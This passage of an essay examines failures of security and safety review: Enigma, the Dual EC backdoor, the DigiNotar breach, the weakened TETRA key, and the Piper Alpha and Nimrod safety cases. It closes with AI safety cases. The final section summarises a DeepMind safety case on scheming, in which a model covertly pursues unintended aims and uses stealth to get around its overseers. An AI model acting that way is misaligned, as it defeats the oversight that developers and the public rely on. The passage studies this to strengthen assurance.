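A reviewer who counts the meetings before estimating how busy the patrols were can always settle on 40 percent and conclude that the cipher is secure. The navy needed to estimate how often patrols alone would lead to meetings before it looked at the actual ones. It could have estimated this roughly from the boats' logs by checking how often they saw Allied forces on days when nobody had recently radioed the boats' positions.

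Without a fixed estimate of how much patrolling was normal, the navy was likely to expect more and more of it. Each time headquarters blamed patrols for a disturbed meeting, it had reason to think patrols were more common, which made the next disturbed meeting less surprising.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan describes something similar in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the US space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. On earlier flights, hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the joints of the booster rockets. The design did not allow for such damage. Engineers and managers examined it, found reasons to consider it an acceptable risk, kept flying, and came to expect it on later flights. Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance. In her account, they mostly followed their procedures, which turned each exception into a precedent,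 and did not knowingly gamble with the crew's lives.

The comparison with NASA is limited because NASA recovered the boosters and could inspect the seals, so its engineers knew the damage was real and argued about how much was tolerable. The German navy could not check what the Allies knew, so it was arguing about whether its security had been breached.

### What some Germans suspected

Meyer objects to the whole picture of a complacent Germany. He thinks the Germans' actions during the war are better evidence of their beliefs than what senior officers told interrogators afterwards, and he supports his case with a good deal of material.

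In late 1942, an intelligence officer took his suspicions about Enigma to General Martini, the air force's chief signal officer. Martini lowered his estimate of its security from 100 percent to 80 percent and banned sending operational orders by radio. The next year, air force intelligence units in northern Italy received orders to send secret reports by teleprinter cipher and to use Enigma only in exceptional cases. A technical sergeant recalled that the reports used codewords for Allied units in case the enemy was deciphering Enigma. In 1944, the army's analysts worked out that a disloyal clerk could betray a daily key by using five message settings agreed in advance, and that even careful checks would not catch him. At security conferences that winter, officers worried that the military Enigma machine had not changed throughout the war.

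This is convincing evidence that many individuals had doubts, but weaker evidence that they suspected cryptanalysis in particular. The study of the disloyal clerk was about treachery, and moving secrets off the radio protects against several kinds of leak. Meyer concedes that the Germans never made the simple changes that would have stopped the codebreakers, and infers that they apparently never discovered the codebreaking.

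He also notes that they never lost confidence in the teleprinter ciphers. The British were reading one of those too, so some of the people who distrusted Enigma moved their most important messages from one broken cipher to another. They had no better way to test the new cipher than they'd had to test the old one.

Meyer wonders what Martini's 80 percent could have meant. If it meant a one-in-five chance that the enemy was reading the air force's orders, that risk would easily have justified giving a few good analysts a month of real traffic to try to break. The air force restricted its use of radio instead. According to the Army Security Agency, the intelligence officer's evidence was not enough to make the air force give up the machine. Neither account mentions anyone proposing a step in between.

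### The charge of hindsight

Thimbleby warns that people who know an outcome tend to exaggerate how obvious it was. The German reviewers had to choose among many possible causes, most of which were real, without knowing which was the right one.

The choice of case makes this worse. Enigma is famous because its reviewers were wrong, and few people write about reviewers who correctly judged a cipher sound. Suspicious reviewers also make mistakes, as the Americans apparently did when they concluded that Germany had broken the convoy cipher's replacement. A German review that cleared the U-boats' cipher in the summer of 1942 would have been right even if its reasoning was no better than in 1941, because Bletchley Park could not read the cipher at the time.

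Testimony from people who didn't know the outcome is less distorted by hindsight. Weierud and Zabell point out that the Allies questioned Fricke, Buggisch and their colleagues after the war without telling them anything about the break. Buggisch could still list five weaknesses in the army's Enigma: the fast rotor moved too regularly, the other two moved too seldom, the machine held too few rotors, the clerk had too few to choose from, and nobody could rewire the reflector. The Army Security Agency thought that correcting any one of these could have prevented the Allies from breaking the machine.

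This doesn't remove hindsight completely, because Buggisch was asked about weaknesses after Germany had lost the war. His list also doesn't mention that no letter could be enciphered as itself, which the British used to place their cribs, or that so many messages contained the same stock phrases. An analyst trying to break a month of real German traffic might well have noticed both.

It is fairer still to judge the reviewers on what they wrote at the time. In 1940 the army's mathematicians knew what equipment the Poles would have needed but doubted that they had it. In July 1944 the navy's experts could imagine a machine that would break their cipher, but did not think it worth building one to settle the question. In both cases, the reviewers could have recorded that they did not know whether the enemy had such equipment, and what they would expect to see if it did.

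## 2006–2025: Three later cryptographic failures and the replies of those responsible

In 2006 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) faced much the same problem as the German navy's experts in 1944. It was publishing a standard for random-number generators, and it knew that one of the four generators could contain a back door, a secret that would let whoever held it defeat the encryption. NIST did not know whether anyone held that secret, but decided that this was unlikely. It left the generator in the standard, then told everyone to stop using it seven years later.

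### A random-number generator from the NSA

Encryption software makes its secret keys from random numbers, so anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys, however good the cipher is. The software typically collects a little real unpredictability and uses an algorithm to stretch it into as many random-looking bits as it needs. NIST's standard described four such algorithms, two from NIST and two from the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American government communications and intercepts foreign ones. One of the NSA's was Dual EC, short for Dual Elliptic Curve.

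Dual EC depends on two public values, P and Q. Kelsey, a NIST cryptographer who worked on the standard, explains in *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review* (2015) that whoever picks P and Q can do so in a way that creates a back door or in a way that proves there is none. The NSA supplied the values in the standard and told NIST that it had generated them in a secure, classified way, so nobody outside could check.

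In 2014 seven outside experts examined how this had happened, and NIST (2014) published their individual reports. According to Bart Preneel, a Belgian cryptographer on the panel, NIST staff asked in October 2004 who had generated the values and were told that the NSA had said not to talk about it. By 2005 the banking-standards committee developing the generator knew that a back door was possible, and two cryptographers had filed a patent application describing how to avoid one.

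In 2006 researchers also found that Dual EC's output was slightly biased, which broke the standard's own requirements. The committee could have removed the bias by throwing away more of the output, but the NSA said this was unnecessary, and NIST agreed. NIST learned only later that the fix would also have made any back door impractical to use.

Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson described the possible back door at a cryptography conference in August 2007. In November, the security writer Bruce Schneier drew attention to it in *Wired*. NIST replied that it had "no evidence" that anyone knew the secret numbers, and therefore "no plans to withdraw the algorithm".

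But NIST would probably have had no evidence even if the NSA did know the numbers. As far as anyone knows, nobody can calculate them from P and Q, and an intelligence agency that had them would keep quiet and read the traffic without leaving a trace. Silence was therefore about equally likely whether or not the NSA knew them (a likelihood ratio close to 1), as it was when Heinz Bonatz took the Allies' silence as a sign that Enigma was safe. NIST could have asked the NSA to show how it had chosen P and Q. Or, as the computer scientist Edward Felten suggests in his report for the panel, it could have generated new values in a public ceremony, so that nobody would have needed to trust the NSA.

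NIST did have reasons for its decision. The US Department of Defense was already using Dual EC as the NSA had specified it. Nobody at NIST was an expert on elliptic curves, so its staff concentrated on the other generators and relied on the NSA for this one. The NSA had also earned some trust. In the 1970s it had made unexplained changes to the internal tables of the Data Encryption Standard (DES), an earlier American cipher, and people suspected sabotage. Cryptographers eventually worked out that the changes protected DES against an attack that academics had not yet discovered. (The NSA also had the key shortened to 56 bits, which did weaken the cipher.)

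As a concession, NIST also added a method for users to generate their own P and Q and prove that they had done so honestly. But it advised them in the standard to use the NSA's values, to avoid "potentially weak points". Kelsey says the alternative seems never to have been used. The NSA defended its values as a way to protect existing investment. Preneel finds this argument very weak, because two devices can communicate with different random-number generators. NIST could have allowed other values without disturbing equipment already in use.

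In September 2013 newspapers reported that documents leaked by Edward Snowden described an NSA programme to insert weaknesses into commercial encryption. Within days NIST advised against using Dual EC and reopened the standard. In early 2015 it was still working on removing Dual EC from the standard.

The leak contained no new mathematics and no proof about Dual EC. Felten thinks it highly likely that the NSA built in a back door and that NIST believed in good faith that there was none. Steven Lipner of Microsoft, another member of the panel, saw no clear sign that either agency had deliberately undermined the generator. Preneel calls NIST negligent but could not tell whether it had been complicit. So NIST acted on suspicion in 2013. It could have done the same in 2007, but it had a different opinion of the NSA then.

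A NIST employee told the panel that the agency had asked itself, "Do we think there is a trapdoor?" It should have asked whether to include an algorithm that could have one, which would have been much easier to answer because the answer did not depend on the NSA's intentions. Felten adds that leaving Dual EC in would have been a mistake even if NIST had known the NSA was honest, because the mere possibility of a back door discourages people from using the standard.

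This rule, applied strictly, would affect much more than Dual EC. The NSA also helped choose the elliptic curves that NIST recommends for digital signatures, and it could have picked weak ones if it knew of a kind of weakness that nobody else had discovered. There is no evidence that it did, and Preneel reports that most experts believe the curves are sound. Felten proposes a sensible compromise, which is to generate new curves in public and recommend those, but allow the old ones so that existing equipment keeps working.

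NIST has since reformed its procedures, promising to name NSA staff as authors when they help write a standard and to answer every public comment in public. It also needed better records, because it had trouble working out afterwards who had decided what about Dual EC and why. Kelsey says of these changes that "mostly they're not enough". He considers it more important to hire cryptographers who can judge the NSA's advice for themselves.

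### The certificate that DigiNotar missed

Web browsers rely on companies called certificate authorities to establish that a site calling itself google.com really belongs to Google. These companies check who owns a site and sign a digital certificate confirming it. Each browser has a list of authorities it trusts, and it normally accepts a certificate for any site from any of them. A break-in at one small authority can therefore endanger the users of any site.

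DigiNotar was a small certificate authority in the Netherlands, founded in 1998 as a collaboration of notaries. The Dutch government used its certificates for services such as vehicle and property registration, and the company could also issue legally binding electronic signatures.

*Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), the final report by the security firm Fox-IT, describes DigiNotar's safeguards. The signing servers stood in a room behind a hand scanner, a PIN lock and a pair of interlocking doors. Two people had to approve each certificate request. The network was divided into 24 segments, and its layout followed best practice. However, the firewall between the segments had 156 rules, many of them exceptions.

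An intruder got into DigiNotar's public web servers on 17 June 2011, reached the signing servers through the office network on 1 July, and made the first false certificate on 10 July. The hand scanner did not stop the intruder, who was working over the network.

DigiNotar had an automated daily check that was well suited to detecting this. It compared the certificates the company's servers had signed with those in its office records, and a mismatch would have been a very strong sign that something was wrong. But the check had stopped working. When it was running again on 19 July, it immediately found false certificates.

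DigiNotar formed a response team and revoked the false certificates the same day. On 20 July its staff found more of them, along with a message from the intruder, and revoked these certificates the next day. On 25 July the company brought in an outside security firm, which delivered its report two days later. Staff found and revoked another batch that day. By the end of July they believed they had contained the intrusion.

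Each search had turned up certificates that the one before had missed, which was a reason to expect more. Revoking the false certificates one by one would work only if DigiNotar had a complete list, and it had no way to get one. The signing servers kept their logs on machines that the intruder controlled, and Fox-IT later found that someone had tampered with the logs, so DigiNotar could not rule out further false certificates by finding no suspicious entries. The outside firm had identified one compromised signing server, but Fox-IT found that the intruder had compromised all eight and had made at least 531 false certificates.

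DigiNotar had a further warning on 28 July. When a browser receives a certificate, it can check with the authority whether the certificate is still valid. DigiNotar noticed that a check on one of the false certificates had come from an Iranian address.

The same logs contained much more evidence. One of the certificates DigiNotar had missed was valid for every Google site. Between 30 July and 29 August, DigiNotar's server received 654,313 requests about that certificate. It answered "good" every time, although the certificate did not exist according to DigiNotar's records.

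DigiNotar's server approved any certificate that was not on its list of revoked ones, as was prescribed at the time. On 1 September, two days after starting work, Fox-IT had the company reverse this, so that the server approved only certificates on a list of known valid ones. This effectively revoked all the remaining false certificates, including any that nobody had found. The change might also have rejected some genuine certificates if the office records were incomplete, but DigiNotar already knew in July that an intruder had been signing certificates on its servers.

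A Gmail user in Iran discovered the Google certificate. Google's Chrome browser made an extra check on certificates for Google's own sites, and on 28 August the user posted its warning on a Google support forum. The German government's computer emergency team alerted its Dutch counterpart, which contacted DigiNotar the next day, and DigiNotar revoked the certificate. By then somebody had used it to impersonate Google to users at 298,140 internet addresses, nearly all of them in Iran, and could probably read their email. (Fox-IT warns that addresses are only a rough guide to the number of people.)

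DigiNotar had told its outside security firm about the intrusion, but not the public. Dark Reading's *Stolen Digital Certificates Compromised CIA, MI6, Tor* reports that the company acknowledged the breach publicly only after the attacks on Google's users. If it had told the browser makers in July, they could have stopped trusting its certificates before the attack began in earnest on 4 August.

This would probably have destroyed the company. Fox-IT explains that if an authority cannot rule out further false certificates, the rules require it to revoke everything the affected servers have issued, and software makers to remove it from their lists of trusted authorities. Most browser makers had stopped trusting DigiNotar by early September, and a court declared it bankrupt on the 20th. Revoking all but a few of its certificates took until November. So the people judging how far the intrusion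 had gone knew that admitting they couldn't tell might put them out of business. A rule this severe protects users once a breach is known, but it also gives a company a strong motive to believe that it has found every false certificate.

### The 80-bit key in police radios

Police forces, armies, railways and pipeline operators in more than 120 countries use a radio standard called TETRA. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) developed it in the 1990s with four ciphers, TEA1 to TEA4. TEA2 was for European emergency services, TEA3 was for emergency services elsewhere, where export rules allowed, and TEA1 was for general use. ETSI published most of the standard but kept the ciphers secret, and radio makers had to sign a confidentiality agreement to see them.

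All four ciphers nominally had an 80-bit key. In *All cops are broadcasting*, Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels (2023), of the Dutch security firm Midnight Blue, describe how they recovered three of them from radio software. They found that TEA1 shrinks its 80-bit key to 32 bits before using it.

An 80-bit key has 2⁸⁰, or about 1.2 × 10²⁴, possible values, while a 32-bit key has 2³², or about 4.3 billion. One graphics card tried every 32-bit key in 52 seconds. At the same speed, trying every 80-bit key would take 2⁴⁸ (about 2.8 × 10¹⁴) times as long, or about 460 million years. The number of possible 80-bit keys is misleadingly large, as was the number of Enigma's plugboard settings.

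Unlike the Germans, the designers of TEA1 knew how weak their cipher was, but the people using the radios did not. One of the designers told Crypto Museum that the shorter key was a condition for export approval, that ETSI's specification required it, and that it was clearly visible in the code. An ETSI spokeswoman said that the radio makers knew too. Hackaday's *Did TETRA Have A Backdoor Hidden In Encrypted Police And Military Radios* (2023) mentions a leaked American diplomatic cable from 2006 about exporting Italian TETRA radios to Iran. The cable describes their encryption as "less than 40-bits". Researchers at the Ruhr University Bochum had also found the weakness after an anonymous source gave them two of the ciphers, but they did not intend to publish it.

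Midnight Blue reported its findings to the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre in December 2021 and made them public on 24 July 2023. Critical Comms' *Five TETRA vulnerabilities found, as full findings released* notes that the centre's guidelines allow six months for this kind of disclosure. This one took three times as long, partly because TETRA's makers and users were hard to track down.

ETSI replied the same day in a joint statement with an industry association (ETSI, 2023). It denied that the short key was a "backdoor", saying that export regulations had determined its length. It also said that the research had affirmed TETRA's overall strength, that it knew of no attacks on working networks, and that it had already released revised standards in October 2022. To remedy the weakness in TEA1, it recommended adding end-to-end encryption, which scrambles a message all the way from one radio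 to the other.

Brian Murgatroyd, who chaired the ETSI committee responsible for TETRA, defends these decisions in the journalist Kim Zetter's *Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created TETRA "Backdoor"*. He says his group would have preferred the strongest possible key but could not have exported it. A separate group of experts had designed the cipher with help from governments, and his group learned about the reduced key only when it received the cipher.

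The export rules are a good explanation for the 32-bit key, but they do not explain why customers thought they were buying 80 bits. ETSI could have published the real key length without revealing anything else about the cipher. When Zetter asked why it had not, Murgatroyd answered that the algorithms were private. He also argued that customers could have guessed that the ciphers differed in strength, since there were several. Zetter pointed out that a pipeline company would only hear about the cipher it was allowed to buy, and Murgatroyd agreed.

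Murgatroyd said he could only assume that 32 bits had probably been enough 25 years earlier. This is hard to believe. According to NIST's briefing for its 2014 panel, searching all DES keys had become practical by the mid-1990s, and there are nearly 17 million times as many 56-bit DES keys as 32-bit keys. According to Crypto Museum, Midnight Blue's researchers responded to ETSI's claim by running their attack on a 1998 laptop.

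ETSI's statement that it knew of no attacks was also weak evidence. An eavesdropper can break TEA1 just by listening, so the network's operators would not notice. Zetter said that an intelligence agency would not tell ETSI about such an attack either, and Murgatroyd conceded the point.

The official answer to another question seems to have been right. Midnight Blue had found an odd flaw in one of the tables inside TEA3. Murgatroyd asked British government cryptographers, who told him that it did not weaken the cipher. Zetter objected that a government would say that even if it were false. She then asked Gregor Leander, a cryptographer at Bochum, whose team examined the table. He thought it very poorly made but could not see a way to exploit it. His answer was stronger evidence than the government's because he had no obvious reason to give it if it was false.

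In that interview, Murgatroyd said that ETSI was also keeping its newest ciphers secret, on the strong recommendation of governments. ETSI was free to publish them, and he did not know why it didn't. By autumn ETSI had changed its position, which Zetter, in *Standards Body Considers Uncloaking Secret Encryption Algorithms*, attributes to the backlash over its secrecy. In October a meeting of operators, users, manufacturers and governments agreed to publish all the ciphers, old and new. Announcing the decision in November, ETSI (2023) gave the same reason as its critics, that outsiders can find the flaws in a public cipher before it goes into wide use. It published specifications in 2024.

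Meijer and colleagues had warned that TEA4 might also be weaker than advertised, because ETSI had approved it for the same commercial market as TEA1. Soon after the ciphers became public, an academic study of them, *Cryptanalysis of TETRA Encryption Algorithms Episode 1*, reported that TEA4 has a reduced key of 56 bits.

The end-to-end encryption that ETSI recommended as a remedy also needed checking. In 2023 Meijer and colleagues wrote that they could not vouch for TETRA's version, which was proprietary and hard to obtain, and called for someone to study it. They later did so themselves. In a CCC conference talk, *The WHY, the How, the What. An assessment of TETRA End-to-end*, they recount being scammed over a Motorola device before extracting a version of the encryption from a Sepura radio. They found that one variant cuts its 128-bit key to 56 bits and that an attacker could insert false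 voice traffic into an encrypted channel.

iTnews' *Researchers poke further holes in TETRA encrypted wireless comms* reports that intelligence agencies and special forces use this kind of encryption. A press report that Schneier quotes in *Encryption Backdoor in Military/Police Radios* adds that it is unclear who has the weakened variant. The finding does not show that end-to-end encryption is a bad remedy in general, and a full-strength version might serve very well. But an owner who followed ETSI's advice in 2023 could have replaced one secretly shortened key with another. The German officers who moved their messages from Enigma to a teleprinter cipher had taken a similar risk.

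### What the official checks covered

All three safeguards had passed some kind of official check. NIST's validation programme tests whether encryption products follow its standards, so it did not catch the fault in Dual EC, which was in the standard itself. More than fifty validated products included Dual EC. To pass with it, a product had to contain the NSA's original P and Q, so a manufacturer who distrusted those values and left them out would have failed validation.

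Other members of ETSI's expert group evaluated TEA1, and export authorities had to approve it. The evaluators' specification called for a 32-bit key, so the short key was not a defect by their standards. The export authorities wanted to make sure the cipher was not too strong.

DigiNotar's case was different because the rules it was supposed to follow were mostly good. An auditor with a checklist could have confirmed that it had a hand scanner, two-person approval, a segmented network, an intrusion-prevention system and a daily check for unexplained certificates. But the intrusion-prevention system was on its default settings, and it gave many false alarms because it stood in front of the firewall instead of behind it. The daily check was broken when the company needed it. According to SC Media's *DigiNotar breach fallout widens as more details emerge*, Fox-IT's interim report also found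 weak passwords on the most critical servers and no anti-virus software on some of them.

A red team would probably have found several of these problems by trying to break in. Fox-IT recommended that certificate authorities have regular penetration tests, in which hired attackers do this, and not use the same team every time. But a penetration test shows only what one team managed to do in a few weeks, and a team that fails may just not have been good enough.

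Compliance checks are still worth having. A routine check revealed the intrusion at DigiNotar, and most customers cannot test a cipher or a certificate company themselves. But it is a mistake to treat a pass as evidence about something the check did not cover. If a validation programme would approve Dual EC with or without a back door, its approval is no evidence about whether one exists (a likelihood ratio of 1).

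### How long the warnings took

| | Insiders knew | Outsiders warned | Those responsible acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual EC | 2005: the standards committee knew a back door was possible | August 2007: conference talk | September 2013: NIST advised against using it |
| DigiNotar | 19 July 2011: its own check found false certificates | 28 August 2011: forum post | 29 August 2011: it revoked the Google certificate |
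| TEA1 | 1996–97: the designers built in the short key | December 2021: report to the Dutch authorities | October 2022: ETSI released new ciphers |

The outside warnings took about six years to produce a response in the first case, one day in the second and ten months in the third. The figure for TETRA overstates the researchers' influence, since Murgatroyd says work on the new standard had begun in 2019. It also makes ETSI's response look better than it was. Most radio owners could not have learned about the short key until July 2023, and no software update can lengthen the key without making a radio incompatible with others that still use TEA1.

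The researchers' independence mattered as well as their skill. Midnight Blue could have applied to ETSI for the ciphers, but the confidentiality agreement would have prevented it from publishing what it found. It instead recovered the ciphers from a radio it had bought, and says that a non-profit foundation, NLnet, paid for the work. The radio makers had known about the short key for years, but they had signed the agreement and made money from selling the radios. The terms on which outsiders test AI models raise the same issue of whether they can publish what they find.

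The speed of the response also depended on what the outsiders could show. The Iranian user's post included the false certificate, which DigiNotar could not dispute. Midnight Blue could decrypt traffic from an ordinary radio in its laboratory. Shumow and Ferguson could show only that a back door was possible, because proving that the NSA had one would have required the secret numbers that go with the NSA's own P and Q.

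An organisation that waits for a demonstration will therefore keep a generator like Dual EC until somebody leaks the secret. Felten's recommendation to NIST avoids this problem. He wants NIST to make back doors in its standards technically impossible wherever it can, and where it can't, to state in the standard that one could exist and how users can limit the damage.

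## 1988–2026: Safety cases from oil platforms and aircraft to AI

Felten wanted NIST to write down how its own standards could fail. Since 1992, British law has required something similar from operators of offshore oil platforms. An operator has to write a safety case, which lists the ways its platform could cause a major accident and explains how the operator prevents each one, and get the regulator to accept it.

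### Piper Alpha

The law followed a fire on Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the British North Sea. On the evening of 6 July 1988, workers started a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed its safety valve for maintenance. The permit that recorded the removal had not reached them. Gas escaped and exploded. Two neighbouring platforms kept sending oil and gas into the pipelines they shared with Piper Alpha, and the fire grew far worse as pipelines burst. The disaster killed 167 people, many of whom had gathered in the accommodation block to wait for helicopters that could not land in the smoke.

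Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry, reported in 1990. A government inspector had visited Piper Alpha the month before the fire without discovering how badly the shifts handed over unfinished work. The rules at the time mostly prescribed equipment and procedures, so an operator could comply without asking what might destroy the platform. Cullen wanted to require operators, who knew their platforms best, to ask that question and show the regulator their answer, as British nuclear sites already did.

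### Claims, arguments, evidence and assumptions

Suppose an operator claims that people in the accommodation block can survive there for two hours after any fire it considers possible. The operator might argue that the walls hold back the heat, the ventilation shuts when it detects smoke, and emergency valves cut off the fuel, so the fire burns down in time. Each step needs evidence, such as a furnace test of a wall panel, a log of ventilation drills, and a calculation of how much oil and gas lies between the valves and the platform.

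The operator also makes assumptions. It might assume that crews on neighbouring platforms will stop pumping as soon as they see the fire.

That assumption would have been false on Piper Alpha, and an inspector would not have discovered this by testing the wall panels. The operator might not have known either. But once someone writes the assumption down, a reader can ask who on the next platform has the authority to stop production, and whether they have ever practised doing it.

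In a real safety case, the main claim rests on many smaller claims, each with its own argument, and only the lowest ones rest directly on evidence. Engineers often draw this structure as a tree. The method lets operators decide how to make their equipment safe, which suits new technology that has no detailed rules yet, but it also lets them decide what to argue.

### Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006, the Royal Air Force Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Helmand province in Afghanistan, soon after refuelling in the air, and exploded. All 14 people on board died. The Nimrod was a reconnaissance aircraft from the 1960s. Its makers and the Ministry of Defence had finished a safety case for it 18 months before the accident.

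The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, an aviation barrister, to investigate. His terms of reference, reprinted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, also covered how the armed forces compiled safety cases in general. His report, *The Nimrod Review*, came out in October 2009.

Haddon-Cave (2017) explains what had gone wrong in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to the nuclear industry. Fuel leaked in the bottom of the fuselage and touched an exposed pipe that could reach 400 degrees. The crew could not get to that part of the aircraft, which had no automatic fire extinguisher. Design decisions and modifications since the 1960s had created the danger. Haddon-Cave uses Vaughan's phrase "normalisation of deviance" to describe how Nimrods had leaked fuel in the 1970s and 1980s without alarming anyone.

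BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases of the Nimrod safety case, and a Ministry of Defence team carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to *Normalisation of deviance* in the London Review of Books. Haddon-Cave called it "a lamentable job from start to finish". The review's summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, concludes that a team working with proper skill and care would have found the fire risk and prevented the loss.

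He blamed the belief, shared by nearly everyone involved, that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for thirty years. Bruxelles2 (2009) quotes his finding that the safety case then became essentially a paperwork exercise. A team that is already sure an aircraft is safe sees an unresolved hazard as incomplete paperwork, so finishing it quickly seems sensible.

Thirty years of flying was weaker evidence of safety than it seemed. Suppose a design flaw has a 2 percent chance each year of destroying an aircraft in the fleet. A fleet with that flaw has a 0.98³⁰ ≈ 55 percent chance of flying for thirty years without losing an aircraft to it, so a clean record only cuts the odds of such a flaw roughly in half. (It would be much better evidence against a flaw that destroyed an aircraft every few years.) The aircraft had also changed, so the early years of the record were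 weak evidence of its later safety. It was older and harder to maintain, the RAF had modified it for refuelling in the air, and from the late 1990s it flew much more, over Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq.

BAE Systems presented the work as complete, and the ministry's side signed it off during a PowerPoint session. But BAE had not closed or properly mitigated 40 percent of the hazards, including the one that Haddon-Cave holds responsible for the loss of XV230. He found that the company had not told its customer how many hazards it was leaving open. The ministry's team then closed the remaining hazards on paper and left the hot pipe unchanged.

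Hardly anybody at RAF Kinloss, where the Nimrods were based, knew that the safety case existed. The aircrew and engineers there were the people most likely to know where the aircraft leaked, but none of them had helped to write it.

QinetiQ, the independent adviser, didn't help much. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* quotes Haddon-Cave's complaint that the ministry and QinetiQ "did not ask some intelligent questions". QinetiQ was rightly a separate company from the one that wrote most of the safety case, but that was of little use if QinetiQ did not challenge the work.

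BAE Systems replied that "the cause of the accident will never finally be determined", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash [includes company responses]*. This had some basis, because the enemy's presence had cut short the work at the crash site and most of the wreckage later disappeared, though investigators had photographs and recovered recording equipment. But the criticism of the safety case does not depend on the exact cause of the fire, because a hot pipe near leaking fuel, in a bay with no extinguisher, was a serious hazard whether or not it destroyed this aircraft.

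### What Haddon-Cave wanted to change

Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases invaluable. He objected to the thick, glossy documents that consultants wrote to show that equipment was safe, and recommended that the ministry rename safety cases "risk cases". He wanted them to be short and easy to read, and wanted the people who fly and maintain the aircraft to play a major part in them. John McDermid and Tim Kelly, safety researchers at the University of York, had suggested to him that a safety case should argue that "the risks are controlled" and list what still needs fixing, since no system is absolutely safe.

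Kelly had also catalogued ways safety cases go wrong. One is the "apologetic safety case", which takes the form "X doesn't quite work as intended, but it's OK because...". Its writers are avoiding a redesign that would be too expensive or politically awkward. The German officials who put off the changeable Enigma rotor may have done something similar.

Haddon-Cave's advice to bring safety cases in-house is consistent with the lesson of the German navy's inquiries into its own cipher, because writing a safety case and judging it are different jobs. People who work with a system every day know things about it that a consultant would miss, but they are also more likely to have stopped noticing them. It therefore makes sense for insiders to write the case and for outsiders to attack it. With the Nimrod, neither group did its part.

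### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, who studies engineering accidents at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), thinks the task of writing a safety case encourages confirmation bias. Engineers already try to build safe systems and usually believe they have succeeded. If a regulator then asks them to argue that the system is safe, they will look for supporting evidence and find some.

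In a 1960 experiment, Peter Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule and asked them to find the rule by proposing other sets of three. Many guessed something like "add two each time" and proposed sets such as 8, 10, 12. Wason told them each time that the set fitted, because the rule was only that each number must be larger than the last. To discover this, they had to try a set that broke their own guess, such as 1, 2, 50.

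Leveson proposes that safety engineers try to show that the system is unsafe. Haddon-Cave made a similar complaint when he called military safety cases self-fulfilling prophecies, but he proposed a milder remedy, renaming them "risk cases". A new name doesn't give anyone a reason to look for problems, and the ministry later rejected the idea, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments*.

The Nimrod example supports Leveson's objection only in part. The team's belief that the aircraft was safe came from its flying record, and they would have held it without a safety case. Their list of hazards at least included the fatal one, and the list might not have existed if nobody had required it. But they had nobody whose job was to take an open hazard and argue that it would bring down an aircraft.

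### Looking for defeaters

Many supporters of safety cases accept Leveson's point and try to build that job into the method. They ask a case's writers and reviewers to search for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim or the step from the evidence to it. The writers and reviewers then have to answer each defeater by changing the system, finding better evidence or weakening the claim.

Imagine that the Nimrod team had claimed that a fuel leak near the hot pipe would not destroy an aircraft, and had cited thirty years without such a loss as evidence. The facts in Haddon-Cave's speech supply at least three defeaters:

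| What it attacks | Defeater | A possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| The claim | Nobody can reach a fire in that bay, and it has no extinguisher | Fit an extinguisher, or stop using the pipe |
| The evidence | Much of the record comes from before the heavy flying of the late 1990s | Count only recent flights, and count leaks as well as losses |
| The step from evidence to claim | Fuel did leak, so the aircraft may have survived by luck | Find out how close past leaks came to the pipe |

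The first defeater is the most serious because more data cannot remove it. Somebody has to change the aircraft or admit that a fire there would probably be fatal. The other two show that the thirty good years were poor evidence, but not that the aircraft was dangerous. Reviewers who treat all three as items to tick off would miss that difference.

The most developed version of this approach is Assurance 2.0, which the computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby set out in a 2021 manifesto. Under their method, a case is complete only when no credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion. If the writers leave a smaller doubt unresolved, they must assess the risk it poses, tell the decision-makers, and get them to accept that risk. These requirements would have made it harder to hide the Nimrod's open hazards in a PowerPoint session.

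Writers using Assurance 2.0 can weigh their evidence with likelihood ratios. They can also write a counter-case, a full argument for the opposite conclusion, which is close to what Leveson wants.

The safety case then depends on which doubts count as credible. In 1940 the German army's mathematicians considered a valid defeater, that the Poles might have built the machinery, and dismissed it. Assurance 2.0 would have required them to cite evidence against it, and having none might have embarrassed them into looking further. But a reviewer who is sure enough of the answer can dismiss almost any doubt as not credible, and the method can't address defeaters that nobody has thought of.

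### The first proposals for AI

Two papers brought safety cases to advanced AI in 2024. In March, Joshua Clymer and colleagues sorted the arguments a developer might make into four kinds: the model is too weak to do serious damage, safeguards would stop it, it is trustworthy, or other trustworthy AI systems have judged it safe. In October, Marie Buhl and colleagues proposed in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) that developers of the most capable systems be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. The UK's AI Security Institute began writing safety case templates the same year.

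At first, most of this work discussed what an AI safety case might look like. By 2026, there was a published example detailed enough for outsiders to critique.

### An outside review of a Google DeepMind safety case

In 2025 Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case for the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro model. It dealt with scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims that its developer did not intend. They argued that the model was not capable of causing severe harm by scheming even if it had such aims. They did not try to prove that it had none, which would have been much harder.

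The argument has two premises:

1. To cause severe harm, a scheming model needs both situational awareness (some understanding of what it is and where it is running) and stealth (the ability to get around its overseers) equal to that of the most skilled humans.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

If both premises are true, the conclusion follows. DeepMind supported the second premise with tests of each ability. Since a model that lacks either ability is supposed to be harmless, the argument can still hold if one set of tests is wrong, but not if the first premise is wrong. If a model that is bad at stealth can also cause severe harm, its poor results on the stealth tests don't show that it is safe.

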